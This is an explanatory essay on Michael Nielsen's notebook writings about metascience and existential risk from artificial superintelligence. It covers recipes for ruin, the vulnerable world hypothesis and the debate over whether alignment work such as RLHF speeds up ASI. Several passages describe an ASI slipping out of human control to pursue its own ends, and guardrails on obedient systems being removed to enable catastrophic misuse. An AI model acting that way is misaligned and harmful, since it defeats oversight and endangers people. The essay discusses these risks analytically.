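# Michael Nielsen's notebook essays on AI existential risk and metascience

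## What is Michael Nielsen's notebook, and how does he think science could improve?

Michael Nielsen is a physicist and writer who publishes long working notes on a personal website he calls his notebook. Two of its main subjects are metascience and existential risk. Metascience is the study and redesign of the social processes of science, such as funding, hiring and publishing. An existential risk is a threat that could plausibly kill every human, though Nielsen often includes catastrophes that would kill most people.

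He came to both subjects from quantum computing. With Isaac Chuang he wrote *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* (2000), the field's standard textbook. He then campaigned for open science, the free sharing of papers, data and code, which he argued for in *Reinventing Discovery* (2011). His free online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* has had 7 million users, according to *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests* (Nielsen, 2023). He attended the 2015 founding meeting of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, but he recalls in *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) that he decided to stop working on neural networks and declined further involvement. He is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California.

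His essays on AI concern artificial superintelligence (ASI), which he defines as a system that can rapidly learn to do nearly all human intellectual tasks far better than an intelligent human. He uses the term without implying that current language models are close to ASI or far from it. Most discussion of existential risk from ASI has dealt with loss of control, in which an ASI pursues its own ends and people can no longer stop it. It might then destroy humanity without malice, much as people have wiped out other species for convenience. Researchers who take this risk seriously often respond with technical alignment, which is work on AI systems themselves so that they do what users intend and stay within accepted limits.

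The notebook holds finished essays alongside much rougher material, dated and sorted by subject. The list in *metascience* goes back to 2007, and *xrisk* lists ten pieces from August 2023 to February 2026. One of the AI essays is a pretend interview, others are the texts of talks, and the footnotes can run to several paragraphs. Nielsen has added postscripts that attack his own essay, and he publishes corrections. *Which Future?* blamed square windows for the crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet. A month later he added a dated note saying a reader had shown him this was a myth. Such postscripts and corrections don't amount to peer review, and the pieces are best read as arguments in progress.

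Nielsen's AI essays circulated through podcasts, on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, and on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a major topic. His metascience work reached some of the same readers, one of whom copied about twenty of his ideas for funding science into a LessWrong comment, *Unusual social processes that could be (or are being) trialled today*.

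### Is science slowing down?

Nielsen argues for changing science partly because he thinks it has become worse value for money. In November 2018 he and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published "Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck" in *The Atlantic*. They asked physicists, chemists and life scientists to compare pairs of Nobel prizewinning discoveries from their own field and say which was more important. A physicist might compare the Compton effect (prize in 1927) with giant magnetoresistance (2007). Collison and Nielsen then estimated how likely a discovery from each decade was to be judged more important than one from another decade.

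Physicists rated the period from the 1910s through the 1930s, the years of the quantum revolution, above later decades. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *Science is getting harder* that chemists and life scientists rated the second half of the twentieth century above the first, with no obvious trend within it. The case for a slowdown in those fields therefore depends on inputs. The number of scientists and papers grew enormously while the best discoveries got no better, so each scientist or dollar seems to produce less. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* reproduces the authors' conclusion that science "has slowed enormously per dollar or hour spent".

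"Enormously" is too strong a word for what this survey can show. Votes between pairs rank discoveries, but they don't measure how much more important one is than another. The judges also learned physics from textbooks built on the early discoveries, and a result from 1925 has had sixty more years to prove useful than one from 1985. The graph stops at the end of the 1980s because only three physics discoveries made since 1990 had won a Nobel Prize by the time of the survey. In an extract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), Collison and Nielsen call that shortage suggestive in itself. It could also mean that the Nobel committee is working through a backlog before the discoverers die. Clancy doubts this because the committee still acts quickly when a discovery impresses it. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, for example, won in 2020, less than a decade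 after the main work.

Other measures also suggest a slowdown, and some of them don't depend on what scientists think of each other's work. Staša Milojević drew random samples of 10,000 topic phrases from the titles of papers and counted how many were distinct. The count rose through most of the twentieth century, grew more slowly after the 1970s, then stopped rising and dipped slightly. Together, these measures make a slowdown look fairly likely, but it's much less clear that institutions caused it. Clancy's explanation includes a "burden of knowledge", meaning that each generation has to learn more before it can add anything, and reforming grant committees wouldn't remove that. Still, if discoveries are getting more expensive for natural reasons, wasteful ways of choosing projects matter more, so Collison and Nielsen's call for an institutional response can be justified even if institutions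 didn't cause the slowdown.

### Why better ways of doing science don't spread

*A Vision of Metascience* (October 2022), which Nielsen wrote with the AI entrepreneur Kanjun Qiu, is about 30,000 words long and is his fullest attempt at such a response. Nielsen and Qiu ask why the reforms that scientists already want so rarely happen, rather than advocating a single reform.

They argue that science is very good at letting outsiders change its ideas, but that nothing similar exists for funding or hiring. Einstein was a 26-year-old patent clerk when he overturned the physics of space and time, and physicists soon accepted that he was right. Nielsen made the same point in an email he published as a note, writing that decentralised change works pretty well for ideas but "doesn't work at all at the level of social processes". If a graduate student designed a funding agency far better than the US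 National Science Foundation (NSF), it would not grow to overtake the NSF, however good its results.

Nielsen and Qiu give four reasons why science is hard to change. A few large funders and universities control most of the resources, and they weren't designed to change radically. Much of what scientists would like to change, such as the prestige of certain journals, isn't under any director's control. Scientists who want to try something unusual also worry about how future hiring committees will judge it, and even a new institute with its own rules can't remove that worry, because its staff may one day need jobs elsewhere. Finally, success in research doesn't make an institute grow the way profit makes a company grow.

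Nielsen and Qiu admit that their evidence is mostly anecdotal. The idea of awarding grants by lottery dates from 1998, but the first small trials came in the later 2010s. The University of Pennsylvania demoted Katalin Karikó, whose research led to the mRNA vaccines, after funders repeatedly turned her down. Nielsen and Qiu found little sign that the university or the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had studied the mistake. They also note that only one university in the top ten of the Shanghai Ranking changed in 19 years, while the largest companies on the Nasdaq turned over almost completely. That comparison is weak because the ranking counts old Nobel Prizes, which would keep old universities on top whatever they did now.

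They hope "metascience entrepreneurs" will break the deadlock. A metascience entrepreneur takes responsibility for an improvement that can spread across science, usually without controlling a large budget. The job includes writing software, raising money and winning over journals, and colleagues tend to say it isn't really science. For example, Paul Ginsparg built the server where physicists post papers before publication, and left Los Alamos National Laboratory after being called "easily replaced" in a performance review.

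His server spread without anyone's permission because individual physicists found it useful. But many social processes can't be turned into a product. Open access campaigners instead lobbied the US Congress, which from 2008 required NIH-funded researchers to make their papers free within twelve months. Nielsen and Qiu support the policy but are wary of the method, since good lobbyists could also get a harmful policy adopted. Most of all, they want metascience to produce "decisive results", meaning evidence strong enough to convince people who start out hostile or have an interest in the opposite conclusion. An outsider with such evidence wouldn't need the NSF's approval.

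### The replication crisis as the model

Their one full example of a decisive result comes from social psychology. Anthony Greenwald in 1975 and Paul Meehl in 1985 had already described how psychologists published experiments that reached statistical significance and dropped those that did not. If researchers test twenty false hypotheses for every true one at the usual 5% significance threshold, chance will give them about one false positive. So even if they always detect the true effect, about half of their published findings will be wrong.

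Psychologists cited these papers widely but kept working as before. In 2011, Daryl Bem used the field's standard methods to produce evidence that people can sense the future. The next year another team failed to replicate a famous finding that people walk more slowly after meeting words associated with old age. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 authors, reported its attempt to repeat 100 published experiments. A statistically significant effect had appeared in 97 of the original studies but appeared in only 36 of the replications, and the replications' average effect was about half the original size.

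Brian Nosek, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, was one of the main organisers. The NSF and NIH had rejected his proposals in 2007 and 2008, so he paid for much of the work out of his speaking fees. In an interview with The Psychologist, Nosek recalled that once the projects drew public attention, it took about two months to go from a small lab to launching the Center for Open Science as a nonprofit. A foundation set up by the hedge fund billionaire John Arnold and his wife Laura gave the center $5.25 million. Nosek estimated that only about a fifth of the center's staff were researchers in the usual sense.

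The center runs the website behind Registered Reports, a format in which a journal reviews a study's design before anyone has collected data, so referees can't reject the paper for a dull result. More than 300 journals offered the format by 2022. Nielsen and Qiu conclude that the early critics' papers and the crisis would not have been enough without someone to build the tools and persuade the journals.

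Some of the evidence that Nielsen and Qiu treat as decisive has been challenged. Psychologists at Harvard and Virginia objected that the 2015 project had too little statistical power and underestimated how much of the field would replicate. There is a bigger problem with the claim that the new practices work. For that, Nielsen and Qiu relied on a 2020 study by John Protzko and colleagues, including Nosek, in which labs using the improved methods produced findings that replicated every time. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2023 and retracted it in 2024, partly because the authors had incorrectly said that they preregistered certain analyses. The case against the old practices is still good because it rests on several other large replication projects, but the evidence that the reforms fix the problem is now much weaker than it looked in 2022.

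Some critics dislike the model itself. The political scientist Kevin Munger, in *Metascience Manquè*, argues that the attention to replication has held metascience back. He cites Nosek's strategy for changing a scientific culture, which is to make a new practice possible, then easy, normal, rewarding and finally required. The last step fits poorly with *A Vision of Metascience*, which praises Registered Reports but argues that making them compulsory would be a bad mistake, because exploratory work needs more freedom.

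An opinion piece in Undark (2025), written just after the release of plans to cut US science funding for 2026, accused politicians of using the acknowledged flaws of science "as a justification to burn it down". Nielsen and Qiu had worried about the misuse of metascience, but mainly by bureaucrats who would cite it to tighten their control. They had even asked whether a drastic but temporary cut to bodies like the NSF might set off a burst of discovery, though they expected the idea to be unpopular.

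### Three of the proposed programmes

Nielsen and Qiu offer the essay's suggestions as things to try, and they expect many to fail. The failure audit is aimed at funders who say they back risky research. The European Research Council claimed that most of the work it funded was high-risk, and that 79% of projects had produced a breakthrough or a major advance. Nielsen and Qiu doubt that both can be true. Under their proposal, independent auditors would count the failures in each grant programme, and the programme's manager would lose their job if fewer than, say, half of the projects failed. A manager could meet the quota by choosing bad projects, a flaw that Nielsen and Qiu mention but leave for later.

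Tenure insurance would pay young academics who take risks and don't get a permanent post. If 80% get tenure, one in five will claim, so the scheme can pay each claimant five times what they put in. Someone who paid in $8,000 a year for six years, or $48,000, would get $240,000. Nielsen and Qiu say "over $300k" once interest is added, which requires a return of about 6.5% a year. The payout depends on the tenure rate. At Penn State, 89% of those who came up for review got tenure, which would allow a payout of about nine times contributions; a 60% rate would allow two and a half times. The scheme might attract mostly people who expect to fail, unless the university enrolled everyone.

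The Century Grant Program would pay for projects lasting a hundred years, like the carbon dioxide record at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. An endowment would make this fairly cheap. A fund earning 4% a year after inflation can pay out a fixed amount each year for a century if it starts with about 24.5 times that amount, which is roughly two and a half times the cost of a ten-year grant. The purpose is to find out whether scientists have good ideas that they never propose because no funder would wait for them.

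### Why funding schemes are hard to compare

To know whether the new schemes work, someone has to compare them with the old ones. *Developing the science of science*, published in Works in Progress, argues for using experiments, which transformed the study of foreign aid. The best-known attempt in science funding, a 2011 paper by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, tried to imitate a randomised trial. It matched biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds to follow their own interests with similar biologists on NIH project grants. The Howard Hughes group published 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%.

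Nielsen and Qiu like this conclusion but don't think the paper establishes it. They say they would have found reasons to distrust the paper if it had favoured project grants. Nintil's reply to their essay, *Limits and Possibilities of Metascience*, reports general agreement that the paper wouldn't change anyone's mind.

Their deeper objection, which they first made in a separate note in February 2022, is that a scheme that improves ordinary work might suppress rare successes. If a handful of discoveries account for most of the value of science, then even the top 1% of papers is mostly ordinary work. In a simulation they use to illustrate this, the value of each project follows a log-normal distribution under the existing scheme and a power law under the new one, which gives slightly worse typical results but a much fatter tail. They drew 100 projects from the new scheme and 100,000 from the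 old, and repeated this 1,000 times. In about 63% of the runs, the new scheme had a lower median and a lower average than the old one, but a higher average once it had as many projects.

A small trial will usually miss the discoveries that would have justified the scheme, because under a power law the typical value of the best project rises with the number of projects. If *m* is the smallest possible value and α sets how fast the tail thins out, the chance that a project is worth more than *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α. The best of *n* projects is then typically worth about *m* × *n*^(1/α). With α at 1.5, the best of 100 projects is worth around 22*m* and the best of 100,000 around 2,150*m*.

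This is a difficulty for anyone planning a pilot of a few dozen grants. But Nielsen and Qiu assumed the fat tail, and nobody knows which real funding schemes have one. Any new institute with poor results could also use the argument to claim that its great discovery is still to come. As a remedy, Nielsen and Qiu suggest comparing a small lab with a random slice of a big one. They expect that Dynamicland, an experimental computing lab in California, would do well against an equal-sized slice of Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor. That would be fairer, but most slices of Bell Labs would not include the transistor's invention, so we would still learn little about outliers. They also want historians to study the great discoveries in detail, which seems more promising, though slow.

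Recent results from focused research organizations, one of the models they discuss, avoid part of the problem. Each organization is a team of scientists and engineers, often with tens of millions of dollars, that sets out to build one defined tool or dataset. The first began in 2021. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* credits them with the largest map yet of how drugs interact with their targets, and with a 27-fold cut in the cost of proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. A fall in cost can be measured without waiting decades. However, the federation advocates the model, and there is no comparison group, so these results don't show what ordinary grants would have achieved with the same money.

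The NSF has since taken up the approach in a programme called X-Labs, with up to $1.5 billion in funding. It went from a first trial to that scale in about five years, much faster than the history of grant lotteries would suggest, which counts against the claim of near stasis. But this growth came through the kind of central funder that Nielsen and Qiu hoped to bypass. In 2022 they also warned that funders might embrace these organizations so eagerly that other kinds of research would suffer.

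They discussed AI only in an appendix. They wrote that if AI completely transformed science, reforms to funding and peer review might matter little in the long run, but they thought this uncertain enough to continue their work. By November 2023, Nielsen was asking whether speeding up science was a good idea at all.

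## Why does he think superintelligence is dangerous even if it obeys?

Nielsen has doubts about faster science because a deeper understanding of the world gives people more power to do harm as well as good. He argues that ASI would greatly speed up that understanding, and that some of what it found might let one person or a small group cause a catastrophe cheaply and easily. He calls such a discovery a recipe for ruin. In his view, the danger lies in the power ASI provides, whoever uses it, so an ASI that followed every order would still be dangerous if the orders came from a doomsday cult.

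Only part of this argument is about AI. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) writes that he would probably leave the problem to future generations if ASI were not on the horizon.

### Useful and harmful knowledge come together

His usual example is quantum mechanics. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that people could not have had semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology without also gaining the knowledge behind nuclear weapons. In *Which Future?*, he argues more generally that to improve something you have to learn to control it, and that you can often use the same control to make it worse. He admits in a footnote that this argument doesn't cover nuclear weapons, which depend on a sudden chain reaction. He also says that whether deep understanding produces more good than harm is an empirical question about our universe.

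So this first step is fairly modest. It could be true even if every harmful use of knowledge were expensive or easy to block, so the argument depends mostly on the later steps.

### How far can an ASI get by thinking?

Many scientists doubt that ASI would speed up discovery much, because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. Nielsen (2023) takes this objection seriously in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* and describes three barriers to discovery.

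The intellectual barrier is that some problems are hard for any mind. He expects even an ASI to struggle with NP-hard problems, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The resource barrier is that some discoveries need expensive equipment. The physicists who found the Higgs boson were very clever, but they still needed an enormous particle accelerator. Their cleverness did give them better detectors, which probably lowered the cost.

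The experimental barrier exists because some facts could have been otherwise and so have to be observed. Nielsen imagines someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power. This person might work out that a molecule like DNA is possible, but would have to look to learn that human bodies use it. Medicine, psychology and climate science will therefore still need observations, though an ASI might need fewer than people do. Nielsen once wrote on Twitter that a superintelligence in 1800 couldn't have figured out nuclear weapons by thought alone. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the Sun was enough of a clue, because its power source was such an obvious mystery.

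Nielsen expects thought alone to go furthest where people already have an accurate theory that contains the relevant facts. The inventors of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, found a new phenomenon hidden in existing ideas about computation. He thinks many more such phenomena remain to be found, and that a fundamental question is when an ASI could deduce them from the underlying laws. As far as he knew in 2023, nobody could use quantum mechanics to derive even the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how water and other fluids flow.

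In *How is AI impacting science?*, written a few months earlier, Nielsen (2023) treats AlphaFold 2, a system from the AI company DeepMind, as a prototype of what AI was already doing for science. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In a contest held every two years, modellers predict shapes that biologists are about to determine by experiment. The winners in the 2010s typically scored between 30 and 50 out of 100, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. DeepMind later released predicted shapes for 215 million proteins without doing any new experiments.

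Nielsen described this as "just thinking", but AlphaFold 2 had learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out since the 1970s, and working out one structure routinely takes months. Biologists told him that they wouldn't accept a prediction on its own, though it could save them months of work. But OpenFold, a near-copy of AlphaFold 2, performed comparably after training on only 10,000 structures, so a fairly small amount of laboratory data can evidently be enough to make good predictions.

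The mathematics of 2026 is a good test of the other half of his claim, because a proof needs no experiment. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Nielsen had asked about deriving the equations from quantum mechanics, whereas the agents started from the equations themselves. Retraction Watch reported that in October OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. So the intellectual barrier is much lower than it was, but about nine in ten of these attempts still failed.

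These results fit Nielsen's account better than either the view that experiments will always hold AI back or the view that pure thought can discover anything. They also suggest more reason to worry about recipes for ruin that follow from well-understood physics or from computer code, which an ASI might find quickly. If a recipe depended on unknown facts about living things, somebody would have to do laboratory work, which is slower and easier to notice.

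### Recipes for ruin

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a blast of about 6 megatons but got 15, because they had assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would add to the explosion. Some years earlier, physicists had calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and concluded that it couldn't. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen says he is glad that the mistake was about the lithium and not the atmosphere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made nearly the same remark in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in 2019.

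The Castle Bravo nuclear test shows that excellent scientists can overlook a deadly possibility in nature. But only a superpower could have built the bomb, so the accident is poor evidence that mass destruction could ever be cheap.

Nielsen imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is an easy recipe that would let a bright teenager destroy the world with $10,000 and a month's work, without arousing suspicion. The question is about physics and existing technology, so doubts about what AI can do are no reason to dismiss it. Nielsen allows that an ASI might not find such a recipe even if one exists, because it would still fall far short of knowing everything. He later defined a recipe for ruin more fully, as something simple and inexpensive that a person or small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity.

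Many people feel that no such recipe can exist because outputs are usually proportional to inputs. In a postscript of June 2025, Nielsen agrees that this is true in many areas but not all, since one person can start a fire for free and cause billions of dollars of damage. He had earlier estimated that the energy in a one-kilotonne nuclear explosion would cost about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. Nuclear weapons are hard to make mainly because the material is hard to get, so scarce materials can still protect us even when energy is cheap.

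His best-known example is Ice-9, a fictional form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. It stays solid at room temperature and turns any water it touches into more Ice-9, so a single crystal could freeze the oceans. A common reply is that if Ice-9 were possible, it would have formed by chance long ago. Nielsen answers that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules have occurred by chance, while someone who understood water could search for the dangerous ones. This is a good answer for complicated arrangements but a weaker one for simple ones, which are more likely to have formed by chance over billions of years.

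Something a little like Ice-9 has happened on Earth. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved the kind of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, and the gas very likely poisoned many other forms of life. So a microscopic thing that copies itself can change a planet. But the change was slow, and one ancient case isn't enough to tell how likely a fast version is, or whether anyone could make one.

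Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet where fire is a recipe for ruin. Grains of magnesium, each thinly coated in magnesium oxide, cover its surface, and its atmosphere is carbon dioxide. Its inhabitants would never see a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But if one of them made a little oxygen and an intense spark, the magnesium would catch fire and burn across the planet.

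The basic chemistry works. Burning magnesium pulls the oxygen out of carbon dioxide and leaves carbon behind (2Mg + CO₂ → 2MgO + C), which gives off about 400 kilojoules for each mole of magnesium. In a 2024 footnote, Nielsen describes the sands as magnesium oxide, which must be a slip, because magnesium oxide has in effect already burned. It is harder to explain how the planet would stay unburned long enough for anyone to evolve and discover fire. Magnesium is so reactive that it hardly ever occurs as a pure metal in nature, and a meteorite or a bolt of lightning might ignite the sands first. Nielsen says he hasn't done the detailed calculations. His planet is a good illustration of how people can feel safe because they don't know about a danger, but it isn't evidence that such planets exist.

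### How vulnerable is the world?

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is broader than the claim that recipes for ruin exist. He proposes that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly the present state of the world, states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably solve global problems that need cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world GDP falling by more than half for over a decade.

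One form of vulnerability, which Bostrom calls "easy nukes", closely matches a recipe for ruin. But he also includes weapons that reward whichever state strikes first, small harms by billions of people that add up to a disaster, and experiments that go wrong by accident. None of these has to be cheap or easy. Nielsen acknowledges this in his June 2025 postscript, where he calls his own version slightly different and more extreme. He still describes Bostrom's technology as one that "inevitably ends humanity", which overstates a hypothesis with a threshold of 15%. The difference matters because evidence for Bostrom's hypothesis needn't support Nielsen's. The nuclear arms race, for example, is much better evidence for Bostrom's broader claim than for Nielsen's.

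Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is moving the world towards "easy nukes" and warned against relying too much on governance.

In his December 2023 notes, Nielsen contrasted Bostrom's idea with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even with today's weak governance. He already saw the two as ends of a continuum, and by 2026, in *Which Future?*, he preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is. The great powers couldn't have wiped out humanity in 1900, but by 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. In 2026, he says, bioengineering has made world-changing destruction plausibly available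 to smaller groups at much lower cost.

This version is easier to test, because researchers can track how much money and skill a given amount of harm requires. It is also less alarming, because if the world becomes vulnerable gradually, institutions have a chance to respond at each stage. The exception is what Nielsen calls a dominant recipe for ruin, which is extremely difficult to defend against no matter what other technologies people have. The only real protection would be never to discover it. His case for alarm depends heavily on such recipes being possible.

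### Who would use one?

Most people don't want to destroy the world, but in a large enough population somebody will. Bostrom makes this point by appealing to the law of large numbers. If *N* people have access to a recipe for doing so and each has a small independent chance *p* of using it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many people have access. If *p* is one in 100 million, somebody will almost certainly use the recipe when a billion people have it, while the chance is about 10% when ten million do.

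Nielsen's real example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse and killed dozens of people. Nielsen fears that ASI would give such groups the competence they usually lack. But Aum had money, scientists and years to prepare, and it still fell far short of its aims, which suggests that knowledge alone isn't enough. Nielsen also thinks the danger extends beyond a few fanatics, because many ordinary people and governments want power over others and would compete for dangerous technology to get it.

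Nielsen argues that if a rogue ASI could use some capability to take over the world, a person using an obedient ASI could probably do great damage with the same or a similar capability. Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but he thinks others will easily remove those guardrails. He treats the possible loss of control over ASI as a special case of too much power, and says that people who find rogue machines implausible shouldn't conclude that ASI is safe. He has the same worry about using brain-computer interfaces to make people more intelligent, since more capable people would also be better at finding recipes for ruin.

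Nielsen thinks the strongest objection is that institutions will cope, as they have before. He has some sympathy with it, because in his youth he expected disaster from overpopulation and nuclear war, and later saw people deal with many such problems in ways few had predicted. He also notes that violence has fallen over the past four centuries even though technology has given individuals more power. He replies that institutions usually learn from harm after it happens, as with asbestos and leaded petrol, and that ASI could produce new threats faster than institutions can learn. Defenders would have ASI too, but he expects defence to lag because it often needs changes across a whole society.

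Cyber security is an early example of this race. The NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, had forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and so increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. In November 2026, the agency found "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools, CyberScoop reported. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

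The finding supports Nielsen's claim that AI lowers the barriers to causing harm. It doesn't yet support his fear of new threats that nobody can defend against, but it covers only a few months and one kind of attack. It also gives little reassurance to organisations that don't follow good practice, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

### Can anyone prove that the danger is real?

Sceptics often ask for a detailed account of how ASI would lead to ruin. Nielsen thinks three "persuasion paradoxes" make this hard to give. One is that the most convincing account would be a working recipe for causing it, so improving the argument would create the danger. This has some support: the nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor once remarked in public that there was a very simple way to make a bomb, and at least two people then worked out plausible designs. But scientists can sometimes give a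 serious warning without giving instructions. Nielsen himself cites researchers who had been working towards mirror-image bacteria, which immune systems might fail to recognise. They explained the danger in *Science* and publicly gave up the work.

Another paradox is that a strong enough argument would lead people to prevent the disaster. The prediction would then be hard to confirm, but people could still check the reasoning behind it. For example, governments successfully phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and scientists can still test the chemistry as easily as before.

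The remaining paradox is that no path to ruin that people can describe in detail requires superhuman intelligence. This is a good reason not to expect a full scenario, but researchers can still measure the earlier steps, such as whether AI is finding phenomena that surprise experts or making known harms easier to cause.

The paradoxes therefore justify a lack of detail, but they don't strengthen weak evidence. Nielsen accepts that they would hold even if the worry were "total baloney", and that they make it just as hard to argue against the risk. If detailed scenarios would be missing whether or not the risk is real, their absence shouldn't change anyone's mind much.

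Nielsen refuses to give a "probability of doom", which people who work on AI often use to sum up their view, because the outcome depends on what people choose to do. He had heard staff at AI companies use the phrase fatalistically, as though their own choices made no difference, and he calls it a "conceptual hazard", an idea that leads to mistakes just by being used. But a probability can be conditional on a choice, such as companies carrying on as they are. Nielsen's own guess that ASI is one to three decades away is similarly conditional, since it assumes no strong action to stop it.

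An estimate of the probability of ruin would be useful here. In Nielsen's 2023 account, ruin requires that a recipe exists, that an ASI finds it, that the guardrails fail and that somebody uses it. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of ruin is about 41%, and if each has a 50% chance, it is about 6%. Nielsen says only that he has "strong doubts" about all four protections against ruin, which could fit either figure. He admits slowing AI down might have large downsides if he is wrong, so it matters which figure is closer.

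Nielsen concedes that disagreement over the vulnerable world hypothesis comes down largely to intuition. In a footnote to his April 2025 talk, he describes emailing an acquaintance he greatly respects, who thinks the hypothesis extremely unlikely. Neither could prove his case, because the question is "simply too distant from existing evidence". Nielsen thinks people learn different intuitions from different kinds of work. Physicists and chemists have often seen simple rules produce astonishing results, such as nuclear chain reactions, and economists haven't.

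That may make physicists better judges of what nature could contain. It could also mislead them, because a scientific education covers many surprising ideas that turned out to be true and leaves out most of those that didn't. Economists, meanwhile, know about scarcity, which is much of the reason so few groups have nuclear weapons. Nielsen's own confidence seems to have grown despite his concession. In *Which Future?*, he calls it "very likely" that ASI will find recipes for ruin, but he offers no evidence that would settle the argument with his acquaintance.

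He has also asked where such intuitions come from. In *Notes on deep atheism*, Nielsen (2025) discusses "deep atheism", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's term for a basic distrust of reality that goes further than not believing in God. A deep atheist thinks that nothing in the universe is looking after us. People often come to this view through experiences such as losing a child to leukaemia, and rarely through argument. Nielsen calls himself an "optimistic cosmist". He thinks the universe looks indifferent, or even hostile, but that people can understand it well enough to make parts of it safe and good to live in.

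The vulnerable world hypothesis is a reason to doubt that optimism, because the knowledge that makes those places safe might eventually destroy them. Such destruction could explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. Nielsen would like to turn "is reality safe?" into a scientific question, but he doubts that it is well formed yet, since the notion of friendliness may matter only to animals like us. Humanity's survival so far can't answer the question, because we could only be here to ask it if our world had been safe enough.

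## Does he think alignment research makes the world safer?

Nielsen thinks some alignment research is necessary, but that much of it now makes the world more dangerous. He was less sure in September 2023, when he described an "alignment dilemma" in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*. People who take the risk seriously can do practical alignment work, because nobody will learn to build safe systems without it, or refuse, because the work brings ASI closer for little or no gain in safety. He was "genuinely torn", partly because researchers learn fastest when they can test their ideas on real systems. He also disliked that the dilemma divided people who ought to be allies.

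Nielsen had largely made up his mind by April 2025, when he argued in *ASI existential risk* that alignment work makes sense if the key issue is keeping control of ASI, but will "ultimately be counterproductive" if the real danger is the power ASI gives its users. In the June postscript he called alignment a subsidiary goal and compared it to a swimmer's arm strength. A swimmer with weak arms should strengthen them, but one who thinks about nothing else will swim worse. He feared that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic "have made human extinction or some ...", and wrote that he had never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

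In *Which Future?*, Nielsen goes further and calls the idea of powerful and stably aligned AI systems "an oxymoron". But he treats technical alignment as one part of a larger problem, and he says that people still don't want AI systems going rogue. Near the end, he wonders whether working towards ASI might be the only way to help create a good future.

In 2023 he already believed that alignment work speeds up ASI and that aligned systems lead to unaligned ones, but he was still torn. By 2025 he had also begun to argue that companies already pay for plenty of alignment work, so one more person would do more good elsewhere. His harsher verdict depends heavily on this argument.

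### Does alignment work speed up ASI?

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they rate highly. Paul Christiano helped pioneer the method while at OpenAI, and it later made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots. Nielsen contrasts ChatGPT with Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 that quickly learned to use racial slurs. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he writes, newspapers would still be giving AI minor mentions on page 19. He also compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so the control systems are part of what makes the weapon possible.

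Christiano had already defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that companies could have got nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. Holding it back, he said, would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and made later progress more sudden. He also thought researchers had to fix simple failures before they could study harder ones, such as answers that look good to human judges but aren't.

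Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good the models had become.

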